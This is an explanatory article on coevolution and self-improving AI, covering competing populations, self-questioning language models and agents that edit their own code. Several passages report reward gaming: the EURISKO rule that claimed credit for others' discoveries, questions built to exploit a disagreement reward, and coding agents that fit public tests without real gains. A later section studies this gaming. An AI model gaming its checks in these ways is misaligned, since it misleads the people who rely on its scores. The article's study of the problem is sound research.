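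Whole populations can cycle too. Let r, p and s be the shares of a large population that play rock, paper and scissors, and suppose each strategy spreads at a rate equal to its wins minus its losses. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so its growth rate is s − p. The rates for paper and scissors are r − s and p − r. The three rates add up to zero, which means that the product of the shares never changes:

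$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln(r\,p\,s)=(s-p)+(r-s)+(p-r)=0$$

At shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the product of the shares is 0.03. At equal shares it would be 1/27 (about 0.037), so this population can never reach the balanced mixture and circles around it forever. A deviation from balance neither grows nor dies out. Shi, Xie and Li (2025), in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, note that finite populations and random mutation disturb this exact balance but that oscillations often persist, and that a strong strategy can look weak if it is evaluated at a bad phase of the cycle. Cycling can also be useful because it can keep several strategies in the population.

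Simione and Nolfi describe cycling as the most common outcome in experiments with competing robots. Predators and prey kept abandoning strategies and later rediscovering similar ones. Biologists have found a comparable cycle in a species of lizard.

### Disengagement

Selection depends on differences in fitness within a population. If every member of one population beats every member of the other, all the winners score 1 and all the losers score 0, so selection cannot favor the better members of either population.

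Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge demonstrated this with two populations of 25 in the greater-than game. Each individual was a string of 100 binary digits, initially all zeros, and its number was its count of ones. When mutations were equally likely to write a 0 or a 1, both populations reached 100, although mutation alone would have left them near 50. They then biased the mutations so that a changed digit became a 1 75% of the time in one population and 25% of the time in the other. After some early progress, the populations disengaged, which left mutation alone to pull them towards 75 and 25 ones, respectively.

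One remedy is to stop rewarding the stronger side for winning every time. If x is the share of contests that an individual wins, the *reduced virulence* method gives it a fitness of

$$f(x)=\frac{2x}{v}-\frac{x^2}{v^2}$$

where v is between 0.5 and 1. At v = 1, more wins always mean higher fitness. At v = 0.5, an individual that wins half its contests has a fitness of 1, while an unbeatable one has a fitness of 0. The right value of v depends on how unequal the contest is, so later versions adjust it during the run. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge's own method replaces some of the leading population's best members with its worst ones, and does the opposite in the trailing population. In their tests, it kept populations engaged more reliably than automatic adjustment of v and found good solutions about as well.

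### Overspecialisation and forgetting

A quiz player whose rivals ask only about football can win every match by studying only football, then lose to a newcomer who asks about history. This kind of overspecialisation is more likely when a contest tests several abilities and the current opponents use only some of them.

A player who once knew history can forget it without doing any worse, as long as no opponent asks about it. In an evolving population, if mutation destroys an unused skill in 1% of lineages per generation, only about 37% of lineages still have it after 100 generations. When history questions return, the population has to learn the subject again. Forgetting can therefore cause cycles even in contests that have a best strategy. In rock, paper, scissors, by contrast, even a player with a perfect memory has no choice that beats all three.

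### Archives of past opponents

Researchers check for historical progress by saving individuals from each generation and playing current ones against earlier ones. A *master tournament* also uses opponents from later generations. Both tests can run after the experiment, so they measure progress without affecting the experiment.

An archive keeps old opponents in the selection process. In the *hall of fame* method, which Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew introduced in 1997, the best member of each generation enters the archive, and later individuals play against both the archive and their contemporaries. Once the archive holds one rock player, one paper player and one scissors player, every choice averages 0.5 against it. The apparent gain from switching is then much smaller, although still no choice beats all the others.

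An archive can also let selection distinguish between players that all lose to the current opponent. Suppose the current opponent in the greater-than game is 60 and the archive contains 10, 20, 30 and 40. A player at 25 beats two of the five opponents and a player at 35 beats three, so selection can prefer the second player.

Historical progress doesn't guarantee global progress, however. Simione and Nolfi describe an earlier experiment in which predator and prey robots evolved against every member of a growing archive. These robots got better at beating the archived robots but were less effective overall than robots evolved without an archive, because they had adapted to a limited set of similar opponents. Random opponents would be more varied, but they never get stronger, so they cannot prepare a population for strong opponents.

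Simione and Nolfi borrowed the idea of a validation set from machine learning. They used 80 predator robots and 80 prey robots. In each phase, ten robots from one side evolved against ten dissimilar opponents for 100 generations. The program then tested the evolved robots against all 80 opponents and kept the best 80 of the original and newly evolved robots. A change that helped against the ten training opponents but hurt against the other 70 was likely to disappear. Simione and Nolfi report that this method produced long-term global progress, which earlier experiments with competing robots had not shown.

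A single old opponent can serve a similar purpose. Shi and colleagues score each individual partly against a *marker*, a saved individual that they replace only when the population has clearly changed. In rock, paper, scissors, their search ended about 170 times closer to the balanced mixture than the same search without a marker, on a standard measure of distance between distributions. With 1,000 choices instead of three, it ended only about 5% closer. A marker is easy to add, but it may not be enough when there are many strategies to compare.

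### Digital Red Queen

In evolutionary biology, the Red Queen effect is the need to keep adapting just to hold one's place. It is named after a character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay where she is. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied the effect by using a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another in shared memory.

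Their procedure starts with one program, w₀. In round t, it searches for a program that does best in a battle against all the previous winners at once:

$$w_t=\arg\max_w\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Fitness}(w;\{w_0,\dots,w_{t-1}\})\big]$$

At every step of a battle, the surviving programs share a fixed number of points. In a battle between two programs, for example, a program that crashes its opponent halfway through gets 1.5 points and the opponent gets 0.5. Programs therefore score more by surviving and by eliminating others.

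The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes new programs and modifies existing ones. The search sorts them into a grid by how much memory they use and how many processes they start, and keeps the best program in each cell. A program competes for its place only with others that behave similarly, so one early success cannot take over the search. At the end of the round, the best program joins the list of opponents, where the older winners remain unchanged.

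Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 programs written by people. A program that the language model wrote when simply asked for one beat only 1.7% of the human programs on average. Evolution produced a specialist for each opponent, and 96.3% of the human programs lost to or drew with at least one specialist. But most specialists had overspecialised, and a typical one won or drew against only 27.9% of the human programs.

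They then ran several rounds from each of 96 starting programs and measured *generality*, the share of 317 human programs that an evolved program beats or draws with. Average generality increased over the rounds. One of the best programs beat 80.1% of the human programs and drew with another 4.4%. These human programs were not used to choose the winners, so the increase is evidence that the evolved programs improved against more than their current opponents. But later programs also benefit from more rounds of search, so an equally long search against one fixed opponent would help show how much of the increase came from changing the opponents.

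Kumar and colleagues measured cycling by counting sets of three programs in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. They found 77% fewer of these sets when each new program faced up to ten earlier winners from the archive instead of only the latest one. Generality increased in both cases, so some cycling did not prevent overall progress.

Programs from separate runs also became more alike in behaviour, as measured by their scores against each human program, but not in code. This suggests that different programs were arriving at similar strategies. The convergence was weak and visible only across many runs. Part of the slowdown within each run follows from the method, because each new winner makes up a smaller share of a growing list of opponents, but that cannot explain why runs with different starting programs became more alike.

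When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, results worsened most in later rounds. The method therefore still needed variety among new candidates, even though it kept old opponents.

### Courses that evolve with walkers

An environment can also coevolve with a learner without being its opponent. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), Rui Wang and colleagues evolved obstacle courses together with the simulated two-legged walkers that cross them. The first course is nearly flat. From time to time, POET copies some courses and makes small random changes to the copies' gaps, stumps and slopes. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and it prefers courses that differ from earlier ones. The limit on difficulty prevents disengagement because POET rejects impossible courses.

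Each course has its own walker, controlled by a neural network that trains on that course. POET regularly tries walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better there. In one case, a walker on flat ground had settled into a slow, kneeling gait. Its descendant on a course with stumps had to stand up to get over them. When this upright walker returned to the flat course, it replaced the kneeling one and eventually became faster.

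The harder course had taught a skill that the easier course would have rewarded but that training on the easier course had not produced. POET also solved courses that walkers could not learn by training on them directly, and with transfer between courses switched off, it solved none in the hardest category. A generated task can therefore be useful even if it never helps the learner it was made for, so a varied set of tasks is valuable.

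### Language models that set their own questions

The same approach might let a language model improve at reasoning without questions written by people. In R-Zero, a method from 2025, one copy of a model, the *proposer*, writes questions, and another copy, the *solver*, tries to answer them.

The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer serves as the correct one. If p̂ is the share of attempts that give this answer, the proposer's reward is

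$$r(q)=1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|-\lambda\,\text{Rep}(q)$$

where Rep(q) is a penalty for resembling other questions in the same batch and λ sets its weight. Leaving the penalty aside, a question on which four of eight attempts agree earns 1, one on which six agree earns 0.5, and one on which all eight agree earns nothing. The solver then trains on questions of medium difficulty and gets a reward whenever it gives the majority answer. The two copies take turns training.

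The reward peaks at one half for the same reason that virulence is reduced. R-Zero's training method compares each attempt's reward with the average for that question, so the solver learns nothing if all eight attempts get the same reward. A question that is too easy therefore teaches the solver nothing, just as an opponent that always loses teaches a learner nothing.

The early gains are substantial. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that R-Zero raised the average score on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 41.9 to 48.2 for a four-billion-parameter model and from 49.9 to 53.7 for an eight-billion-parameter model.

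Continued training can undo these gains. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smaller model's average mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 by the third iteration, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth. The larger model's score peaked at 54.7 and fell only to 53.1. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) used different tests and a slightly different solver reward. After five iterations, its smaller model still scored 38.3, up from 30.1 before training, while its larger model had gained only half a point. Full collapse is therefore not inevitable, but none of these results suggest runaway improvement.

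Yu and colleagues measured the variety of the questions by counting distinct pairs of neighbouring words, and their index fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It later rose, but only as the questions became extremely long, and longer text contains more distinct word pairs even if its ideas are repetitive. The questions also became harder for the original model, apparently more because they were longer than because they required deeper reasoning.

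Li and colleagues had another language model compare new questions with similar ones from earlier iterations. The share it classified as repeats rose from 71% to 84%. R-Zero's repetition penalty did not prevent this because it only compares wording within a single batch. The proposer can avoid the penalty by reusing questions from earlier iterations, or by turning a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and bicycles that has the same solution.

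### Three ways to keep the questions varied

Yu and colleagues added a small amount of human data, 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions from the web. The proposer received zero to five of these as examples each time it wrote a question, and the solver also trained on them. With this data, question length and variety remained stable. At 5%, the larger model scored 56.7, slightly above the 56.0 of a model trained on the whole collection. The smaller model scored 50.7, well below the 54.3 of its counterpart trained on the whole collection. Yu and colleagues also changed how they selected questions for the solver. Removing that change lowered the larger model's mathematics score by 1.9 points, so the human data do not explain the entire improvement.

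Li and colleagues instead gave the system a memory of its past questions. A separate model translates each question into a short program that solves it, and the system penalizes the proposer if this program resembles earlier ones. The puzzle about cars and bicycles then counts as a repeat. The memory mostly pushes the proposer away from old questions, whereas a hall of fame brings old opponents back as tests. The solver also reviews some of the old questions. The share of repeats fell from 59% to 53%, and scores improved through all five iterations. Without the memory penalty, the smaller model's final score was 49.6 instead of 52.6.

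Dineen and colleagues used a simpler method called *vocabulary dropout*. For each batch of questions, they randomly banned the proposer from using 15% or 25% of words and word fragments, except those needed for formatting. If the proposer relies on one template, part of it will soon be banned. Banning 25% helped the larger model most but made the smaller one worse. It also hurt when a large proposer wrote questions for a smaller solver.

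The table compares the average scores with R-Zero's. Each research team used its own tests, so only the numbers within a row are comparable.

| Change to R-Zero | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the human data (Yu and colleagues) | 48.2 → 49.9 | 53.7 → 55.1 |
| 5% of the human data (Yu and colleagues) | 48.2 → 50.7 | 53.7 → 56.7 |
| Memory and comparison of solutions (Li and colleagues) | 49.1 → 52.6 | 54.7 → 56.5 |
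| 15% of the vocabulary banned (Dineen and colleagues) | 38.3 → 39.3 | 39.4 → 41.1 |
| 25% of the vocabulary banned (Dineen and colleagues) | 38.3 → 36.5 | 39.4 → 43.8 |

### Why the gains stop

The success of these remedies suggests that the solver stops improving because its questions lose variety. Dineen and colleagues tested this more directly. They took the final questions from several of their runs, kept only those whose answers another model could confirm, and trained fresh copies of the smaller model on each set. The average score was 41.3 with questions written under vocabulary dropout and 38.2 with ordinary R-Zero questions. The answers in both sets had passed the same check, so wrong answers are unlikely to explain the difference.

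Variety cannot be the only factor, though. Dineen and colleagues also tried two methods that limit how quickly the proposer becomes certain of its choices. These barely changed the questions' length or structure but raised the larger model's score by about two points.

Another possibility is that the proposer exploits its reward. The reward measures disagreement, which a question can cause without being difficult. For example, if the proposer asks which of two numbers someone is thinking of, the solver will guess each about half the time, so the question earns nearly the full reward but teaches nothing. The growth in question length that Yu and colleagues observed fits this explanation. But when Dineen and colleagues had another model check the medium-difficulty questions from the final iteration, it judged about 90% of those from ordinary R-Zero to be well posed, though many may still have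 been needlessly long or repetitive.

Their answers were a bigger problem. In all of Dineen and colleagues' runs, the share of questions the proposer answered correctly fell from 56–81% in the first iteration to 32–39% in the last. The original R-Zero uses the solver's majority answer instead, which can also be wrong. Suppose a question has one tempting wrong answer, and the solver chooses the right one 60% of the time. The majority of nine attempts will be right about 73% of the time. If the solver is right only 40% of the time, this falls to 27%. Training on the majority answer tends to make the solver give its more frequent answer even more often, which is positive feedback with a tipping point at 50%. R-Zero gives higher rewards for questions close to that point, where the majority is least reliable.

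Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, used majority voting to train the same smaller model on a fixed set of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, without giving it the answers. Its average accuracy on those problems rose from 10.0% to 16.7%, but the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right fell from 32.4% to 16.7%. The two final figures are the same, so the model had become almost certain of its answers, which were right on five problems and wrong on the other 25. This is lock-in, because the model had stopped producing the right answers that could have changed the majority.

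Zhou and colleagues then added a reward for unusual reasoning. Answers that matched the majority always earned more than those that did not, but within each group, solutions unlike the others earned more. Together with two other changes that keep answers varied, this raised average accuracy to 20.6% and the chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts to 40.9%. Without the reward for unusual reasoning, that chance was 35.6%, so much of the improvement in this case came from the other two changes.

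Wrong majority answers can make errors permanent, but gains also stop in systems that don't train on majority answers. In Dineen and colleagues' experiments, the solver trained on the proposer's answers, and the questions still became repetitive. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero and five other self-training methods for 15 rounds each. All six improved, levelled off and then declined, including one that can check its answers by running code. With R-Zero, accuracy on held-out mathematics problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15.

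Wang and colleagues argue that a closed loop runs out of new information. Someone who practises mental arithmetic alone may become faster and more consistent, but practice cannot teach them a fact they have never encountered. To detect this point, Wang and colleagues train a small language model on the questions and answers from round t − 1. They then measure how much harder it finds the next round's text to predict, which they call the *learnable information gain*. If the small model fits the earlier text perfectly, the gain is

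$$C_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t\,\|\,P_{t-1})+H(P_t)-H(P_{t-1})$$

P_t is the distribution of text in round t. The first term measures how far the text has moved from the previous round's, and H is entropy, which measures how varied the text is.

The gain is a useful warning sign because it fell to or near zero before accuracy peaked in all six methods. In the R-Zero run, it reached zero in round 3, one round before the peak. In the other five methods, it came close to zero up to four rounds before the peak. If training stopped once the gain had stayed low for two rounds, average final accuracy across the six methods was 46.3% instead of 39.0%, within a point of the best possible with any stopping time.

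It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the gain can be zero even when the text has changed. Suppose round 1 consists of equal numbers of heads and tails and round 2 consists only of heads. The text has lost all its variety, but the gain is zero because the text has moved by one bit while its entropy has fallen by one bit. Conversely, random nonsense would be hard to predict and could produce a high gain without teaching the solver anything.

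Vocabulary dropout is a better test of whether the model has run out of information, because banning random words adds no facts about mathematics. It still raised the larger model's score by 4.4 points, so ordinary R-Zero must have stopped improving before the model had learned everything it could from its own questions. A lack of outside information may limit the loop, but improvement can stall well below that limit. How close the loop gets depends partly on the variety of questions and the correctness of answers. An experiment could separate these two effects by training identical solvers on either varied or repetitive questions, with either majority-vote or verified answers, in all four combinations.

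## Software agents that edit their own code

R-Zero changes a model's weights but not the program that runs the model. Other systems keep the weights fixed and change the program, which determines what the model sees, which tools it can use and what happens to its answers. A model together with such a program is an *agent*. An agent that can write code can rewrite its own program, and the new version can then make the next change. In this loop, the learner is the program, and the environment consists of the stored versions, the test tasks and the logs from earlier attempts.

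Software that edits its own code is much older than language models. Around 1983, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that solved problems with heuristics, or rules of thumb. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), these heuristics were pieces of code that the program could also create, modify and test. A heuristic could therefore work on other heuristics as well as on the original problem.

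According to an often-told story about EURISKO, one rule gained a high rating by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. Whatever the exact details, if a system rewards rules for recorded credit and rules can change the record, a rule can succeed by changing the record without finding anything valuable.

EURISKO also depended on a judge outside the loop. Ren and colleagues cite a 1987 argument by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that much of the program's success came from its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive heuristics by hand.

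### From proofs to tests

Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003) describes a system that needs no such judge, because it changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. The machine starts with axioms about its hardware, its environment and its own code, and with a measure of utility, U. While it works, it also searches for proofs. It switches to a new program only when it has proved that

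$$U(\text{switch now}) > U(\text{keep the current program and continue searching})$$

The right-hand side includes the value of any better program that the machine might find later, so a small improvement fails the test if waiting is worth more. Schmidhuber could therefore show that each rewrite is globally optimal, within the limits of what the machine can prove. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so a Gödel machine may miss a good change because no proof exists.

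In practice, most changes to an AI system cannot be proved beneficial. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool, a seemingly obvious improvement that may help a coding agent in one setup but confuse it in another. The effect depends on how the language model responds, which nobody can derive from axioms.

In the 1990s, Schmidhuber had already developed the success-story algorithm, which required no proofs. It let a system modify itself and later undid modifications that had not led to a higher long-term rate of reward. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on evidence from experience, but it tests each new version on a set of programming tasks and keeps the old versions. These tests cover only a sample of cases, while a proof would cover every case its axioms describe.

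### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The system starts with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. In the main experiment, the agent used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights never changed. The system made 80 new agents, one per iteration.

Each iteration begins with the choice of a parent from the archive of earlier agents. If an agent solves a share α of its test tasks and has n children that can still edit code, its weight in the draw is

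$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents that have had few children. For example, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.050. One that solves only 20% but has no children gets 0.047, so it is almost as likely to be chosen.

Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, looks for a weakness in the parent by reading its code and the log of a task it failed. The model then proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a programmer. The parent carries out the request by editing a copy of its own code.

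The diagnosing model also receives the hidden tests for the failed task, so it could in principle pass the answer on to the next agent. It is instructed to propose improvements that would work on any software project. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of memorised answers.

The new agent then goes through staged tests, which save money on weak versions. It first tries 10 tasks, and if it can still edit code, it tries 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two agents so far, it gets another 140.

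Every agent that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. A bad edit therefore affects only one branch, and the search can return to any earlier version. The archive also preserves changes that prove useful later. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents.

### What the first experiments showed

Zhang and colleagues tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems in which an agent must change existing code so that it passes tests. The best score rose from 20% to 50% over the 80 iterations. On Polyglot, a set of smaller tasks in several programming languages, the first agent solved 14.2% of the full benchmark and the best agent solved 30.7%.

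The improvements were mostly practical. Later agents could view selected lines of a file and replace a short passage instead of the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best. Some of the gain may therefore have come from using more computation on each task.

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time:

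| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, each new version had to build on the last, and a poor edit made the next improvement harder. In that setup, the score rose by only 3 points on SWE-bench and not at all on Polyglot.

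In the third row, the first agent made every edit and never improved as an editor. It still raised the SWE-bench score by 19 points, almost two thirds of the full system's 30-point gain. The other 11 points appear to come from letting improved agents make the edits. More of the new agents could also still edit code in the full system (51%) than when the first agent made every edit (32.5%).

These comparisons have weaknesses. The SWE-bench runs had equal numbers of iterations but unequal budgets. The full system cost about $22,000 to run, while the versions without the archive or self-editing cost about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system's run three times on Polyglot and got similar scores, but they report no repeats on SWE-bench.

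The changes also helped some models much more than others. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% and the first agent scored 19%. But the best Polyglot agent, developed with OpenAI's o3-mini, solved only about three more of the benchmark's 225 tasks than the first agent did with either Claude model, a gain of about one percentage point.

SWE-bench Verified has since lost credibility as a measure of coding ability. Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Earlier that year, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. These faults cast more doubt on the last agent's score than on its improvement over the first, because both agents used the same model. But a faulty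 test can still misdirect the search by giving a good edit a low score.

### Choosing agents by their descendants

An agent that solves many tasks may not be good at producing better agents. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier variant, the Huxley Gödel Machine, that evaluates a potential parent by both its own results and those of its descendants.

For example, suppose agent A solves 30 of 50 tasks and its descendants solve 80 of 200. Agent B solves 25 of 50, but its descendants solve 130 of 200. If A and B have the same number of working children, the Darwin version is more likely to pick A. The Huxley version adds up each family's results and usually picks B, whose family solved 62% of its tasks, compared with 44% for A's. The choice is partly random, so that a family with few results still has a chance.

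The Huxley version also repeatedly chooses between testing an existing agent on one more task and making a new agent, rather than putting every new agent through fixed stages of testing. It can therefore use more of its budget on promising agents.

Liu and colleagues kept this way of choosing parents but changed the evidence behind each edit. Both earlier systems base an edit on one failed task, which may have failed for an unusual reason. The Mendel version can also compare the same agent's attempts at two tasks, or attempts at the same task by agents from different families. In the second case, the failing agent looks for a useful difference in how the other agent worked and adapts that to its own program, rather than copying the other's code.

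Comparing failed tasks might help locate a fault in an agent's program. Suppose, as a simplified case, that a failed task uses ten parts of the program and one of them is faulty. A random guess finds the fault one time in ten. If a second task fails because of the same fault but uses only three of those ten parts, the chance rises to one in three. But if the two failures had different causes, the three shared parts might all work.

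Liu and colleagues proved that comparisons make successful repairs more likely in a mathematical model where the evidence is sound. Improvement was faster in simulations that they set up to give comparisons this advantage, so the simulations do not show how often real comparisons identify the right fault.

In experiments on real agents, Liu and colleagues report that the Mendel version outperformed the earlier methods. It raised the score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the program around a fixed model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The resulting program scored 96.9% with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These scores are not comparable with the Darwin version's 30.7%, because the Mendel version used different models and started from a much higher score.

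### Making the improver editable

In the Darwin version, the instructions for diagnosing a weakness never change. This version also relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at its tasks will get better at editing itself. That is plausible when the tasks involve programming, but an agent that learns to write better poetry will not necessarily write better code.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, combined a *task agent* and a *meta agent* in one editable program. The task agent does the work, such as grading an answer, and the meta agent changes the program, including its own code. The meta agent is initially told only that it may modify any part of the code.

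| The agent can change | The researchers keep fixed |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the language model | The language model itself |
| Tools and the handling of errors | The tasks and the scoring program |
| The number and order of model calls | The number of iterations |
| Notes and records of past scores | The rule for choosing parents, in the main experiments |

Self-modification goes deeper here than in the Darwin version, because experience can change how the agent looks for improvements. But Zhang and colleagues kept the scoring program fixed, partly so that the agent could not rewrite it to raise its own score and partly so that different runs could be compared.

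They tested the system on several kinds of task, with five runs of each method. In one task, the agent read research papers and predicted whether a conference had accepted them. The final agents had a median accuracy of 71% on papers they had not seen. The first agent scored zero, but only because its answers were not in the required format. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so much of the apparent gain came from learning to use the required format.

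In another task, the agents wrote formulas that rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for moving correctly, and the robot learned from those rewards. The goal was to walk forward during development, but to raise the body as high as possible in the final test. The agents' formulas usually taught the robot to jump, which formulas written for walking do not. The median score was 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 that the robot achieved when the test score itself was the reward.

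The original Darwin version scored zero on both tests in its median run. After the researchers rewrote its diagnosis instructions for the new tasks, it scored 59% on the papers and 0.348 on the robot. Hyperagents scored higher on both, but the differences were not statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can replace some of this human work, but it does not show that the agent does the work better.

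### What carried over to a new task

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the meta agents had learned anything general. They took programs developed on the paper and robot tasks and had them grade solutions to difficult mathematics problems, which was a new task. They held each meta agent fixed and let it produce up to 50 new task agents. The table shows the median gain in accuracy.

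| Carried over from earlier runs | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The task agent | 10 |
| The meta agent | 62 |
| Both | 63 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent. It had learned to record scores, compare versions and keep notes on what had worked, which help with any task. When the researchers did the same with agents from the customised Darwin version, the median gain was zero.

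The gain is less impressive than it looks. As with the papers, the starting score was zero because the answers were in the wrong format. Random guesses among the four possible grades would score about 25% if they were in the right format, and a grading program written by people scored 67% on the same test. But the meta agent still did something useful, since the original one usually failed even to fix the format.

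The editing process could also overshoot. In one run, each correction was reasonable in direction but too large. An agent in generation 55 accepted 25% of the papers, which the meta agent described in its notes as too harsh. The acceptance rate was 53% by generation 64, but by generation 66 it had reached 94%, and accuracy had fallen from 61% to 52%. The meta agent then rewrote the instructions so that the agent would reject borderline papers.

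### When the tests shape the agent

A test suite is part of a self-editing agent's environment, much as a habitat is part of an organism's. The tests determine which versions of the agent get the most descendants, so the agent adapts to whatever they reward. If the tests reward something by mistake or miss something important, the agent adapts to that too.

Some of this happens by chance. Suppose a system makes 40 agents that each have a 40% chance of solving any task, and tests each one on 60 tasks. The best score will be around 54% through luck alone. Testing that agent on 140 new tasks would bring its overall score down to about 44%. The staged tests in the Darwin version therefore save money and also correct for some of the luck in the earlier stages.

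The Polyglot results show a similar drop. The best agent solved 38% of the tasks that had guided its development, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The first agent scored about 14% on both, so the full benchmark was not noticeably harder. The improvement was about a third smaller on the full benchmark than on the development tasks.

More testing cannot remove a systematic difference between the tests and the real goal. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) measured this difference in thousands of attempts by three leading models to improve programs step by step. The models could see their scores on a public set of tests, which served as the proxy measure. The researchers also scored the programs on tests that the models could not see.

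Kernel-Bench is a set of problems about making small programs for graphics processors run faster. In 73.8% of attempts, the public score improved but the hidden score did not. For example, a program might run faster only on the input sizes in the public tests. The same thing happened in 46.8% of attempts on ALE-Bench, a set of problems about designing better algorithms.

The share of attempts that improved only on the public tests rose with continued optimisation, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100 steps. One likely reason is that real improvements become harder to find, while there are still many ways to fit the public tests more closely. A system that keeps every change with a higher public score will then accumulate changes that improve only that score.

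The study calls all these cases reward hacking, but its measure does not distinguish a deliberate trick from a genuine attempt at improvement that fails to generalise. The agents were also improving other programs rather than themselves. The results therefore show how unreliable the test scores can be, but not how often a self-editing agent makes itself worse.

The researchers tried to reduce the problem by having agents review their own work at random times or after a suspiciously large jump in the public score. This sometimes lowered the rate on Kernel-Bench by 17 to 19 percentage points, but it had no consistent benefit on ALE-Bench, and in some settings it made the problem worse.

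Hidden tests are a more dependable check, as long as they never influence which version survives. Once researchers use them to choose between agents, the agents can start to fit them as well. A new set of tests for each round would help, but good tests take a lot of work to write. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) reports that contaminated benchmarks can also change an agent in ways that often persist even after it evolves further on clean ones.

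### Whether the gains compound

If better agents make better edits, each improvement might make the next one larger. But this does not follow from the fact that an agent can improve itself. Suppose the first round of editing gains 10 points on some scale without an upper limit, and each later gain is r times the previous one. The total after many rounds approaches

$$10+10r+10r^2+\dots=\frac{10}{1-r}$$

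if r is below 1. At r = 0.6, the gains are 10, 6, 3.6 and so on, and the total never exceeds 25. At r = 1, every round gains another 10 points, so there is no limit but also no acceleration. Only when r is above 1 do the gains themselves grow. Here r plays the role of the loop gain.

Early results can look almost the same in all three cases. After three rounds, the total is 27.1 if r is 0.9 and 33.1 if r is 1.1. A test with 60 tasks typically has an error of about 6 percentage points, so it could easily miss the difference. Over many rounds, though, the total approaches 100 if r is 0.9 and grows without limit if r is 1.1.

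Most benchmarks make an agent's rate of improvement harder to measure because their scores cannot exceed 100%. Score gains may shrink near that limit even if the agent is still improving at the same rate. They may also shrink because the remaining problems are unusually hard or their tests are faulty.

The experiments so far provide stronger evidence that self-editing helps than that its gains compound. In the Darwin version, improved agents made more useful edits than the original agent did, so some of the gain fed back into the editing process. This does not show that later rounds gained as much as earlier ones.

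The most direct test comes from Hyperagents, in which Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 200 iterations on the mathematics grading task, with the meta agents free to keep editing themselves. Programs that carried over improvements from earlier tasks reached a median accuracy of 64%, compared with 61% for programs that started from scratch, but the difference was not statistically significant. The earlier improvements gave the programs a head start, but there is no clear evidence that they improved the final result.

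Another comparison suggests that the gains were levelling off. The carried-over programs had already reached 63% after 50 iterations with the meta agent held fixed. After 200 iterations with self-editing switched on, the median was only one point higher. These were different experiments with only five runs each, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their results do not establish unlimited or accelerating improvement.

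A fixed language model may limit how much an agent can improve by editing its own code. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) had one model rewrite the program around it while playing text-based games. The system could also rewrite its strategy for making these changes, but its outermost level stayed fixed. Progress rose by 39.3 percentage points on BabyAI and by 15 to 33 points on three other games, but did not rise on NetHack, a much harder game.

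According to Zhou, gains stop when the feedback doesn't distinguish better versions of the agent from worse ones, or when the model isn't capable of the task. If every version loses early in a game and gets the same score, selection cannot favor the better ones. The same problem occurs when one population in a contest always loses.

Even the gains on the easier games may overstate the improvement. The experiments used the same tasks to guide the edits and measure the result, although Zhou found good results on unseen tasks in two sets of simpler puzzles. The model could also reason at length when editing the program but not when playing, so the edited program may have helped partly by storing conclusions that the model could otherwise have reached during the game.

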